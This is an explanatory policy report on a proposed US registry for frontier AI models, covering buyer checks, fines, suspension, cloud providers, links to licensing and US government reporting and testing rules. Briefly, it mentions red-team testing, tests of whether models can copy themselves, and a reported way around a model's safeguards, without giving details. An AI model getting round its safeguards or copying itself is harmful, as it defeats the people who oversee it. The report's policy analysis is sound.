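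The law would have to set a deadline for the bank to stop using Tern 3. A bank with a second model ready might switch in a day, but one that had built its software around Tern 3 could need months. It would make sense to vary the deadline with the reason for the suspension, allowing perhaps a few hours if criminals were using the model to design a weapon and several weeks if Northmoor had only missed an update.

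The bank also can't always tell from the check in step 2 whether a developer has broken the law, because a model missing from the page may be too small to need registering. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to promise large customers that their models are either registered or demonstrably exempt. The bank would mostly have to trust that promise, since it can't measure how much compute went into training. The agency could help by letting developers of smaller models apply for an entry marked "exempt", though its staff would then have more forms to check.

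Many businesses never deal with a model's developer. The bank might buy a customer-service program that a software company built on Tern 3. McKernon and colleagues would also penalise companies that sell access to unregistered models, including makers of phones, search engines and software. The software company would therefore check that Tern 3 is registered and give the bank its own warranty.

### Banks, pharmacies and employers

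McKernon and colleagues borrow the idea from three existing systems. "Know your customer" (KYC) rules require banks to verify who a new customer is, what the customer does and where the money comes from. Before dispensing a controlled drug, pharmacies must check that a licensed practitioner wrote the prescription. American employers must check that new workers can legally work in the country, and some use E-Verify, a federal website that compares a worker's details with government records.

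All three spread enforcement across thousands of private organisations. McKernon and colleagues consider this important because a registry would have few staff. They give the example of the Internal Revenue Service, whose budget limits how many taxpayers it can audit.

Checking a model would be much easier than checking a bank customer, because the buyer would only compare an identifier with a public list. McKernon and colleagues also suggest a logo that developers could display, and certificates like the ones behind the padlock symbol in a web browser. A logo would be easy to copy, so buyers would still need to check the agency's page or verify the certificate. The duty to check could start 6 to 12 months after the registry opened, to give businesses time to learn about it.

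### What happened with E-Verify

Several states require all or most employers to use E-Verify. In *Who Signs up for E-Verify?*, Orrenius, Zavodny and Greer (2020) studied the effect of these laws using confidential federal records of employers that enrolled between 2004 and 2015. Laws covering all employers increased the number signing up each quarter by about 50 to 90 percent. Even so, by late 2015 the share of employers enrolled in the states with E-Verify requirements ranged from 10 percent in North Carolina to about 40 percent in Alabama and Arizona.

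These figures make compliance look somewhat worse than it was. North Carolina exempts employers with fewer than 25 workers, and firms that aren't hiring have nobody to check. Large firms are much more likely to enrol and do more of the hiring, so the share of new hires checked is higher than the share of firms enrolled. The Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes E-Verify, calculated that employers in four states with mandates checked about 56 percent of new hires in the second quarter of 2017. The true share may be lower, because employers can check the same person more than once. A researcher at the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours restricting immigration, did not dispute the low numbers and blamed lax enforcement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Businesses often ignore E-Verify*.

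Many employers skipped the E-Verify check despite severe penalties. Most of the states can revoke a business's licence, but Orrenius and colleagues say the states are unlikely to catch an employer that breaks the rule. However, Arvelo and Litan (2013) found in *Early Evidence Suggests E-Verify Laws Deter Hiring Of Unauthorized Workers* that strict penalties probably do increase compliance. Together, these findings suggest that heavy penalties help, but much less when employers don't expect to be inspected.

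This counts against McKernon and colleagues' hope that a duty on buyers would need little public enforcement. The agency would probably have to audit some buyers every year or ask existing regulators to do it. Bank examiners, for example, could add a question about AI models to their inspections.

A model registry would still have some advantages over E-Verify. An employer must check every new worker, whereas a bank would only have to check a handful of models. The registry could also work with fairly poor compliance. If buyers responsible for 56 percent of business spending on AI obeyed the rule, a developer that refused to register would lose access to more than half of the business market, which few companies would accept to avoid some paperwork.

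The exception is a developer with something to hide, and the E-Verify evidence is more worrying here. Orrenius and colleagues found lower enrolment in industries that employ more unauthorised workers, where checks would have found the most violations. AI buyers might behave the same way. A company that wanted an unregistered model because it was cheap, or because it would answer requests that other models refuse, would have the most reason not to check the registry.

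Lawmakers could reward buyers for checking that a model is registered, as well as penalise them for not checking. Using E-Verify may help an employer defend itself against a charge of knowingly hiring unauthorised workers. A registry law could similarly protect a buyer that had checked a model's registration and kept the record, even if the developer had lied on its form.

### Fines

McKernon and colleagues propose fining developers either a percentage of annual turnover or a fixed amount for each day they fail to comply, with higher fines for serious or repeated violations. They don't specify the percentage. They cite two precedents, the European Union's data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4 percent of global turnover, and the $2.3 billion that Pfizer paid in 2009 for promoting drugs for unapproved uses, which was about 4.6 percent of its turnover.

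Limiting fines to a percentage of revenue suits an industry whose developers can range from university teams to Google, but it works badly for a well-funded start-up with few customers. Under a 4 percent limit, a company with $10 million in revenue would pay at most $400,000, or about 1 percent of the current computing cost of a 10²⁶-FLOP training run. A daily fine would work better in that case because it would keep growing until the company registered.

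Buyers could face fines too. McKernon and colleagues suggest small fines for individuals and minor violations, rising to a "substantial percentage" of revenue for large organisations and major violations. For a bank with $50 billion in revenue, even 1 percent would be $500 million, which seems far too much for failing to check that a chatbot was registered. Under their proposal, the fine would also depend on how heavily the organisation used the model, which would be a fairer starting point than its total revenue.

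### Suspension as an off-switch

In the 2023 proposal, de-registration was the minimum penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosure. In Hadfield's 2026 version, the registry would also work as an "off-switch". If officials detected a serious enough risk, they could suspend a model's registration, and its buyers would have to stop using it. They could do this even if the developer had filled in every form honestly, which raises the question of whether registration has become a licence.

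An off-switch has to work quickly, so checking a model's registration only before signing a contract isn't enough. In the example, the agency suspends Tern 3 in June, but the bank might not look at the web page again until it renews its contract. Hadfield suggests that buyers' software might check a model's status continually, possibly each time it sends the model a request.

The most direct method would be for the bank's software to check the registry before every request. But if customers sent a billion requests a day to registered models, the registry would have to handle about 11,600 queries a second. The agency could also see how often each business used each model. If the registry's computers failed, AI services across the country might fail too.

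Short-lived certificates would avoid most of these problems. The agency could issue Northmoor a new certificate every hour, signed with a secret digital key. Northmoor would attach the certificate to each of Tern 3's answers, and the bank's software would check the signature without contacting the agency. To suspend the model, the agency would stop issuing certificates, and within an hour the bank's software would reject Tern 3's answers. Websites already use similar certificates, though most last much longer than an hour.

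Both designs have a security weakness. A hacker who broke into the registry could switch off models that banks and hospitals depend on, so the agency might need two officials to approve every suspension. A certificate also wouldn't prove that Tern 3 had written the answer, because Northmoor could attach it to a different model's output, at least until methods for fingerprinting a running model are ready.

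The agency could stop a closed model from an American company more simply, by ordering the company to shut it down, if Congress had given the agency that power. Northmoor, for example, could shut down Tern 3 because it runs the model on computers it controls. Checks by buyers would help most when the developer refused to obey or was outside the country.

### Cloud providers

Developers often train and run their models in data centres owned by other companies. Hadfield and colleagues mentioned in 2023 that a developer's service providers could ask it for evidence of registration. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a cloud provider could refuse to supply the computing for a very large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. The provider could also check whether the developer's reports matched its actual chip use,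 and cut off a developer that broke the rules.

Heim and colleagues assess how feasible each task was in 2024 with the information providers already collect for billing and maintenance:

| Task | Feasible in 2024? |
|---|---|
| Identify a customer that uses a lot of computing | Probably |
| Tell large-scale training from ordinary use of a model | Probably |
| Estimate how much compute a training run used | Yes |
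| Check the training data or confirm that a test took place | Only by looking at the customer's code or data |
| Cut off a customer's account | Yes, and providers already do it |
| Block one particular model | Only by looking at the customer's code or data |

These abilities don't fit the 2024 registry very well. Providers are good at noticing a large training run, but under McKernon and colleagues' design the developer doesn't have to register until release, so the provider would have no registration to check during training. At release, the provider can't easily tell which model the customer is running. If the agency suspended Tern 3, Northmoor's cloud provider could cut off the whole company but not that one model. Cloud providers would be much more useful to a registry that required a short notice before training.

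The other difficulty is that some providers would be checking themselves or their business partners. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google have partnerships with leading developers. Heim and colleagues say a company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its own use "internal", but someone outside the company would have to enforce that. A developer could also divide its training among several providers so that none saw a large run. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests that providers share information to catch this, and ask customers whether they are renting the computers to anyone else.

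The United States came close to requiring some of these checks. In January 2024 BIS proposed a KYC rule for American cloud companies and their foreign resellers. They would have had to set up written programs to collect and verify foreign customers' identities, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. They would also have had to report any who trained large AI models that might help with cyber-attacks. The rule left out American customers, so the government would have learned nothing from it about a developer like Northmoor.

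Cloud companies objected. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure firms, said the rule didn't define the covered services coherently or explain what an adequate program would contain. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supported using a compute threshold to define a "large" model, but warned that customers who disliked the checks could go to foreign cloud companies, which were outside BIS's jurisdiction.

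The rule seems never to have taken effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then the Trump administration had repealed Biden's AI order, one of the two executive orders behind the rule. The other, from January 2021, covers identity checks on foreign cloud customers in general.

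BIS turned to cloud computing again in November 2026, this time to keep computing power from China. Since 2009 it had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that couldn't buy certain chips could therefore rent them in a third country. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already provide such companies with significant computing power have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

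The threshold is low by the standards of frontier AI. It is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip power, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40 percent of full speed, these chips would take about ten years to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. Any data centre that could train such a model for a Chinese customer in a reasonable time would therefore be far above the threshold.

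The rule shows that Commerce can make data centres and their suppliers check closely who is renting computers. But it concerns the customer's nationality and does not depend on whether a model is registered. It also formally removed a Biden-era category that would have put the weights of some AI models under export control, so BIS now has one fewer tool for controlling models directly.

### Government contracts and the courts

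The federal government could start by applying the duty to itself. The 2023 proposal covered government buyers, and a purchasing rule could also require federal contractors to use only registered models in their own work. The government did something similar with E-Verify, which it has used for its own employees since 2007. Regulations from 2008 and 2009 required certain contractors to use it too.

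A purchasing rule might influence companies that don't sell to the government. In Missouri, where the E-Verify law covers only public employers and government contractors, more than 25 percent of all employers had enrolled by late 2015. That was a higher share than in three of the states that required nearly all employers to enrol. Orrenius and colleagues can't explain the Missouri figure, so it is weak evidence. But a company that has set up a check for its government work may well find it easier to use the same check everywhere. However, a developer that didn't want federal business could ignore the rule, and a later president could withdraw it.

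Commercial law offers a penalty that is cheaper to enforce. Hadfield points out that a company's ability to sue depends on its registration with the state. In New York, for example, a company from another state that does business there without registering can't sue in the state's courts until it registers and pays what it owes. Its contracts remain valid, and its customers can still sue it.

Lawmakers could apply the same rule to AI models. If Northmoor sold access to Tern 3 without registering it, and the bank refused to pay, Northmoor would have to register before it could sue. The rule wouldn't require inspectors, because the bank's lawyers would raise the point. It would have the most effect on large contracts that customers pay in arrears, and almost none on small customers who pay in advance by credit card. It would also do little to punish a developer that could register late and then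 sue, so it would work better as a reminder to register than as a deterrent.

### Open-weight models

Suspension would have little effect on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The agency could tell businesses to stop using it, and careful ones would obey. But the copies would still work, and a criminal who wanted help with a cyber-attack would ignore the suspension. Officials would need to learn about a danger in these models before release, since they couldn't do much about it afterwards.

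Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model for internal work should have to check that the model is registered. She thinks it depends on the risks. Extending the duty to internal use would be simple to write into law but hard to enforce, because the business would need no supplier and might leave no record visible to outsiders.

But many businesses pay a hosting company to run these models for them, choosing from a list of open-weight models. The company knows which models it is running, so it could check each one against the registry and remove any that lost its registration. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider, but these services may be the easiest for a registry to regulate. A customer who rented only the computers and loaded a model privately would still go undetected.

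Someone also has to register the model. If a developer such as Z.ai released one online without registering it in the United States, every American business using it might be breaking the law. European chemicals law deals with a similar problem by making importers register the substances they bring in. An American hosting company could likewise register a foreign model, though it would have to leave many answers blank. It could count the parameters and run tests, but it wouldn't know what data the developer had trained the model on.

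### Foreign developers, internal use and small buyers

The buyer's duty would work best against a foreign company that sells access to a closed model. An American agency would struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no American office or assets, but it could still penalise the developer's American customers. Hadfield therefore argues that registration would in practice become a condition of entering the American market. This would matter a great deal to a company that wanted American revenue, but it would not affect a foreign developer that sold only at home, even if criminals used its model against Americans.

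The duty fails completely when a company uses its own model internally, because there is no buyer to check it and the company has no sales to lose. The 2024 design does not cover such models. Even if a law did, the agency would have to rely on fines, reports from employees and, if the developer rents its computers, the cloud provider.

Small buyers are a lesser problem. About 62 percent of American workplaces have fewer than five employees, and the E-Verify evidence suggests that many of them would never check the register. McKernon and colleagues accept that prosecuting every member of the public who uses an unregistered chatbot would waste public money. Hadfield's 2026 version limits the penalties to commercial purchasers, which would still cover a hairdresser who uses a chatbot to answer emails. It would be more practical to put the duty on the app store or software company that supplied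 the chatbot, and to exempt businesses below a certain size unless they deal directly with a model's developer.

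## Would registration lead to later rules, or turn into a licence?

McKernon and colleagues intend the registry mainly to support future regulation, so its value depends partly on rules that don't exist yet. A later law could apply to "registered models", so that legislators wouldn't have to write a new definition of a frontier model, which is hard to do well. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) uses this example to argue that an agency should set such definitions, because it can change them faster than a legislature can.

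If several laws relied on the registry's threshold, the agency could update them all at once by changing it. But if officials lowered the threshold to register a few more models, they might also bring small companies under testing rules meant for companies as large as Google. Each later law should therefore be able to set its own, higher threshold within the register.

The filings would also be evidence for later rules. Federal agencies must give reasons for a new rule, and courts can strike down a rule that lacks support. But courts have generally expected agencies to show the public the main data behind a proposal, and most registry entries would be secret. The agency could publish totals instead, reporting, for example, that 12 of 30 model families had no biology tests, without naming the families.

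The officials who read the filings could also help write any later rules. Winter and Bullock expect harsher and less competent rules from a government that waits until the danger is obvious.

### Three rules that could use the register

For example, suppose Congress made companies report serious incidents, and a hospital and an online pharmacy each reported that a chatbot had given dangerous advice about doses. The chatbots have different names, but both reports include the identifier for Tern 3, the invented model from the sample entry, so officials can see that both chatbots use the same model. The model's registry entry also gives them Northmoor's emergency number and its plan for responding to faults. However, a developer that slightly changed a model would only have to report the new version's name. If the fault began with a small update, officials would know which version was involved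 but not what had changed.

Congress could also require outside tests, perhaps an independent biology test for every registered model trained on genetic data. Officials would find Tern 3 through its training-data entry, and its test results would show that Northmoor had run no biology tests. The entry on openness would affect the deadline, because testers must finish checking an open-weight model before anyone downloads it. But the tick-box for genetic data doesn't show how much the developer used, so a model trained on a few gene sequences from a textbook might face the same test as one trained on millions.

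Under tiered access, only some users could have the strongest models. A law might limit a model to vetted customers if the model solved more than 60 percent of a set of hacking exercises. Tern 3 solved 31 of 50, or 62 percent, so the law would cover it. The entries on security and monitoring would help officials judge whether Northmoor could keep unvetted people from getting access. But Northmoor chose its own exercises, and a rival could stay below 60 percent by choosing harder ones. Congress would need to require common tests for tiered access to work.

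### The "foot in the door" dispute

McKernon and colleagues deny that the registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. Their denial covers only regulation that is excessive, so it would do little to reassure someone who thinks any licence for AI is. They also suggest that governments might, in extreme cases, order a pause in developing certain models and use the registry to find developers that disobeyed. Hadfield and colleagues, whose plan already bans unregistered models, call registration "an important foundational step" towards licensing.

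Critics can argue that a registry could turn into a licence even if everyone involved had good motives. A licensing system needs a list of companies, trained staff and a way to stop sales, and the registry would supply all of them. Lawmakers could then add a pass mark with one more sentence in the law. Officials would also have an incentive to hold models back. If a registered model helped with an attack, the public would ask why they had left it on the market, but few people would hear about a useful model they had delayed. Winter and Bullock, who want governments to collect more information, accept that regulatory systems are often harder to change than people expect.

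Some advocates openly describe a path to stricter rules. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* starts with light reporting duties and explains how each could grow. Developers would first share their own safety tests, then outsiders would test the models, and eventually regulators would decide whether a risky model could go on sale. Governments could also keep companies that refused oversight from getting large numbers of advanced chips. Belfield calls this path "incremental, iterative and moderate", but critics fear roughly this kind of gradual expansion.

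Supporters of licensing also have a good argument, because registration alone does not prevent a developer from releasing a dangerous model. Northmoor could truthfully report that Tern 3 helps beginners make a dangerous virus, release the model the same afternoon and still comply with the registration law. Registering now and legislating later also depends on Congress acting in time, and Winter and Bullock note that it passed only 27 laws in 2023. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) favours a system in which developers make a safety case, a structured argument that the model will be safe enough to release, before they start building it.

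Winter and Bullock take a position in between, opposing strict regulation for now but wanting governments to be ready to impose it. They consider the objection that a regulator will look for reasons to use its powers, and reply that Congress and the White House can supervise the agency. They add that the power to collect information isn't easily abused. This is a good defence of a simple register, but a register that also lets the agency stop the sale of a product is different, because that is a substantial power.

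Their own example also makes White House supervision less reassuring. They describe a dispute in which the Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. An off-switch could be misused in the same way.

### When does suspension become licensing?

Registration resembles a licence if developers must register a model before release and officials can remove it afterwards. Registration still sets no standard that the model must meet, so how much it differs from a licence depends largely on the grounds for removal.

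If the agency suspends Tern 3 because Northmoor hid a test result, Northmoor can fix the problem by filing the result. But suppose Northmoor filed everything honestly, and another developer then finds that similar models can help design a virus. Hadfield gives a case much like this one as a reason for suspension. Northmoor would have nothing to correct, so it would have to persuade officials that Tern 3 is safe, perhaps with tests that no law had required. The officials would then be making a licensing decision after the model's release instead of before it.

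An overloaded licensing agency keeps new models off the market, while an overloaded registry does not. But a registry could also delay sales if officials could keep asking questions before accepting a form. China's filing system works as an approval in practice.

The US Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, defines "license" to include a registration or other form of permission. If a model had to be registered before it could lawfully be used, its registration would probably count as a licence. This would help developers, because an agency must normally give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before suspending the licence. But the Act makes exceptions for wilful violations and for public health and safety, and officials would probably rely on the safety exception whenever they suspended a registration to stop a model being used.

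### Pesticides and securities

US pesticide registration turned into a licensing system. In 1947 Congress required manufacturers to register pesticides with the Department of Agriculture before selling them across state lines. The department could object to a product but couldn't refuse to register it, because the manufacturer could insist on "registration under protest" and sell it anyway.

In 1964, two years after Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* drew attention to the damage pesticides did, Congress let the department refuse unsafe or ineffective products and remove them from the market. The Environmental Protection Agency took over in 1970. *Federal Insecticide, Fungicide and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) Enforcement* describes this as the start of a policy shift from safe use on farms to reducing unreasonable risks to people and the environment. Congress rewrote the law along those lines in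 1972. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Law*, further changes in 1988 focused on reregistering older pesticides. A manufacturer that had registered a product under the earlier, lighter rules could therefore face stricter ones later.

Both sides can cite this history. The register became a licence, but only after 17 years and an act of Congress, and until then the department had to register products it objected to.

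Approval can also benefit the companies that need it. farmdoc daily (2026), commenting on the *Durnell* decision, argues that the pesticide label shields manufacturers and lets them blame farmers for any harm. An AI company might likewise want a government licence to show a jury. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed licensing to the Senate in May 2023, so pressure to turn a registry into a licence could come partly from industry.

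Federal securities law, by contrast, has kept registration separate from approval of the investment for more than 90 years. By 1933 many states let officials block the sale of shares they considered a bad deal, but Congress based the federal system on disclosure instead. A company must register its shares before offering them to the public, and the registration takes effect after 20 days unless the government acts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can block or suspend a filing that is misleading or incomplete, but must lift the suspension once the company corrects the filing. It can't stop a company from selling a bad investment that the company describes honestly.

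SEC staff can delay a company's registration, though they have no power to judge the investment, because companies usually agree to postpone the 20-day deadline while staff comment on their documents. Congress has also attached many duties to registered companies, such as annual reports and audits, but it did so in separate rules, much as the registry's proponents say they would.

| | Hadfield's AI registry | Securities since 1933 | Pesticides since 1972 |
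|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agency refuse entry? | No test to pass | Only for a faulty filing | Yes, if the risks are unreasonable |
| Who has the burden of proof? | Left open | The SEC, to show the fault | The manufacturer, to show acceptable safety |
| Grounds for removal | Faulty disclosure or serious risk | Faulty disclosure | Unreasonable risk |
| Hearing before removal? | Left open | Yes | Yes, except in an emergency |

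Securities regulation may have stayed with disclosure because the people most at risk are the buyers, who can read the documents and decide not to buy. Pesticides can poison people who never bought them. Frontier AI is more like pesticides, since the victims of an AI-assisted attack need not be customers of any AI company. If a registered model contributed to a disaster, Congress would probably face the same pressure as in 1964.

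### How to keep them apart

Congress could borrow several safeguards from securities law:

1. A complete filing would register the model automatically after a short period, perhaps five working days. The agency could return a form only for missing or contradictory answers.
2. The agency could suspend a registration only for false, missing or outdated information. It would have to give written notice first and restore the registration once the developer corrected the filing.
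3. Stopping an honestly registered model would require a separate emergency power. The agency would have to show evidence of danger, and the order would end after 14 days unless a court extended it. Federal courts already put this limit on restraining orders that they issue without notice.
4. Developers could appeal any suspension quickly to a court.
5. The agency could update the compute threshold, but only Congress could add conditions for registration.
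6. Nobody could advertise registration as government approval. The SEC's register has this rule, whereas McKernon and colleagues suggest that developers might display a "stamp of approval".

People who want licensing would object most to the emergency power, because the agency might have to prove a danger that nobody had tested for. As a compromise, the order could require the developer to hand over its model for testing during the 14 days. Developers would lose some sales to false alarms, but they would know when the order ended and who had the burden of proof.

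The fifth safeguard would slow the 2024 plan to require safety tests for registration once good tests exist. Even if developers didn't have to pass, someone would have to decide whether they had run the tests properly. An official who could reject a test as inadequate could keep a model off the market, so a registry might gradually become a licensing system without anyone announcing it. To prevent this, Congress would have to decide in advance what counts as a completed test, or let independent testers certify that a test was completed.

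None of this would bind a later Congress, which could turn registration into a licence with an ordinary vote, as it did for pesticides. But blocking a registry wouldn't prevent licensing either, because Congress could pass a licensing bill such as the MONITOR Act without creating a registry first.

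## What happened when the US government required developers to report?

For about a year, the United States required AI developers to report on their largest models. President Biden ordered the reporting in October 2023, the Commerce Department sent out a compulsory survey the following January, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The requirement is still the closest the federal government has come to a registry, but it was notification rather than registration, because companies had to report events such as training runs and their models gained no lasting legal status.

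### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register (2023), covered companies that were developing a "potential dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to. "Dual-use" means here that people could turn a general-purpose model to seriously dangerous ends, such as making weapons. The companies had to report:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack
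- who owned and held each model's weights, and how they guarded against theft
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done about any problems

The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidance on these tests. Until then, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, find and exploit flaws in software, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

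Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its capacity and location, though the 2024 registry design asks only for capacity.

The order set temporary thresholds, which the Commerce Secretary could replace. The reporting rules covered general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genes, the threshold was 10²³, a thousandth as much. These models are usually far smaller than chatbots but might help someone design a pathogen. The rules also covered clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at 40 percent of full speed, a cluster of that size would take about 29 days to train a model at the 10²⁶ threshold.

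The biological threshold is hard to reconcile with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which must be trained on broad data, work in many contexts and have at least tens of billions of parameters. A model trained only on gene sequences might meet none of these conditions, so its developer could have argued that the reporting duty didn't apply.

### Could the Defense Production Act support it?

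Biden needed legal authority for the order and chose the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to keep the military supplied. Section 705 lets the president gather information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Wilfully refusing to answer is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. BIS already used this power to survey industries that the armed forces depend on.

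BIS explained why it was using the Act in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). It said makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software already build AI into their products, so the government needs to know how many companies can make advanced models, whether the models are reliable enough for military use, and whether an enemy could disable them. BIS said the government must also prepare for enemies who use such models.

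Critics could reply that this turns a law about supply into a law about safety. Most BIS surveys cover topics such as employment, production, supply chains and finances. Whether a chatbot can copy itself is a very different question, and BIS's argument linking it to supply was rather weak. BIS said the answer would help the government decide whether to invest in countermeasures. A single survey is also easier to describe as an industry study than quarterly reports with no end date. BIS had less room to read the Act generously after June 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges should stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

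No court ruled on whether the Defense Production Act authorized the reporting requirements before Trump revoked the order. The government would probably have won on most of them, because the Act's wording is broad and its definition of national defense includes homeland security. Courts are most suspicious when an agency uses an old law to make a decision of vast economic importance, and it is hard to describe reporting requirements for a few rich companies that way. The demand for test results on subjects such as self-replication looks more vulnerable to a legal challenge.

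Hadfield and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a registry could begin under existing law, although they had in mind the laws on export controls and sensitive information. They were right about collecting information, since Commerce issued its survey on 26 January 2024, only 88 days after Biden signed the order. But section 705 only lets an agency gather information. The agency can't use it to ban unregistered models or require a bank to check a model before using it, and the 2023 proposal relied on a ban to make developers register.

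### The rule that BIS proposed

BIS itself identified the companies that received the January survey. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to identify themselves. Anyone in the United States, and any American company, would have to email BIS by the next quarterly deadline if they planned a training run above 10²⁶ operations within six months. BIS would send back questions on the subjects in Biden's order. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to fill any gaps in its answers, and 7 days to reply to follow-up questions. If it stopped large training runs, it would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

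Suppose Northmoor, the invented developer of Tern 3, planned to start training that model in November 2026. The rule would have required it to tell BIS by 15 July, because the July notice covered plans up to mid-January. Under the 2024 registry design, officials might first hear of Tern 3 in February 2027, just before its release. The BIS rule would also have covered a model that Northmoor trained only for internal use, but not one that a Chinese company trained in China.

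BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies were above its thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It estimated that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, this is about 83 hours each per quarter, or two weeks' work for one employee. Even at $300 an hour, reporting would have cost the whole industry $1.5 million a year, when the computing for a single 10²⁶-operation training run cost about $70 million. The estimate may be too low, because BIS could also ask about other subjects. But it would have to be at least ten times too low for reporting to become a serious cost for companies of this size.

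BIS took public comments until 11 October and particularly wanted views on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store answers that it called "extremely sensitive". The schedule would have been easy to relax, perhaps to the twice-yearly updates that McKernon and colleagues recommended. Keeping the answers secure was a harder problem, and having companies announce their training plans by email was a poor choice.

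The proposal also changed the definition of a cluster. Biden's order counted only machines in a single data centre, with a network faster than 100 gigabits a second. BIS raised the speed to 300 gigabits and dropped the single-data-centre condition, making it harder for companies to avoid reporting by spreading their machines over several sites. BIS would survey models trained mainly on biological data separately.

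The rule never took effect. Trump called the reporting requirement one of Biden's most "radical practices" and a threat to innovation, according to Loesel (2026), a policy analyst at the free-market James Madison Institute.

### What companies told the government

The information companies reported in 2024 is not public. BIS treats survey answers as confidential business information, and section 705 forbids publishing them unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defense. BIS has confirmed only that it sent the survey and collected answers.

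In the proposed rule, BIS wrote that the 10²⁶ threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the survey answers probably described plans, security and tests more than finished models above the threshold. Oddly, BIS's range for the number of companies still started at zero eight months after the survey. BIS may have kept the range wide to protect its respondents, or it may not have known the number.

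This secrecy makes the experiment much less useful as evidence, because neither supporters nor opponents of a registry can name a decision that the reports improved or a trade secret that leaked. The experiment does show that Commerce could issue a compulsory survey within three months, using powers and staff it already had.

### How voluntary testing became a kind of licensing

The Trump administration mostly left frontier developers alone for its first sixteen months. By May 2026, Loesel was complaining that the administration, which had revoked the reporting duty, was reportedly building something "remarkably similar, and arguably more intrusive".

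On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary early-access scheme and its 30-day limit. An earlier outline allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order explicitly rules out requiring a licence or advance clearance.

Ten days later the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models (Lee, 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. A company that can't check every user's nationality would struggle to obey such a ban without withdrawing the model. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the decision apparently came after Amazon reported a way around the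 model's safeguards. The government had not tested the model formally or agreed on a threshold for danger.

This also tested the 2023 idea that export controls could support a registry. The controls got a model off the market quickly, but the legal basis for using them was weak. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, export rules control the release of technology to foreigners. BIS has said that potential access alone is not a release, and a model's answers don't exist until somebody asks for them. BIS could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the administration had abandoned the Biden-era category for model weights in May 2025. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the action a "standardless export letter".

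OpenAI followed on 26 June, confirming that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). By August, many critics shared the view expressed in the title of the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

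The order's text says otherwise, and the text matters in court. Just Security, a legal affairs site, argued in June that the administration couldn't lawfully require approval without a statute authorizing it, and that judges would quickly block an attempt. But judges can block a requirement only if someone challenges it, and other companies had good reason to cooperate rather than sue after watching Anthropic's models disappear.

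### How officials hear about new models now

The oldest surviving arrangement is the testing agreements between NIST and two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. These let NIST, through CAISI, examine each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements left out other frontier developers and didn't require anyone to publish the results.

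The voluntary framework under Order 14409 reaches more companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to it at a White House meeting in early August, according to Fortune (2026). The administration kept the text, the thresholds and the covered models secret. In a letter of 9 September from the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked the president to publish the text. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wondered in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

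The National Security Agency (NSA) has a leading role in the testing. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director declined in August to say which companies were taking part. According to the headline, the agency wanted access to all models, so it presumably didn't have that access yet.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the framework could miss risks if a major developer declines to take part, if officials define the covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short. The order also selects models by their ability to carry out cyber-attacks, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses might not be covered.

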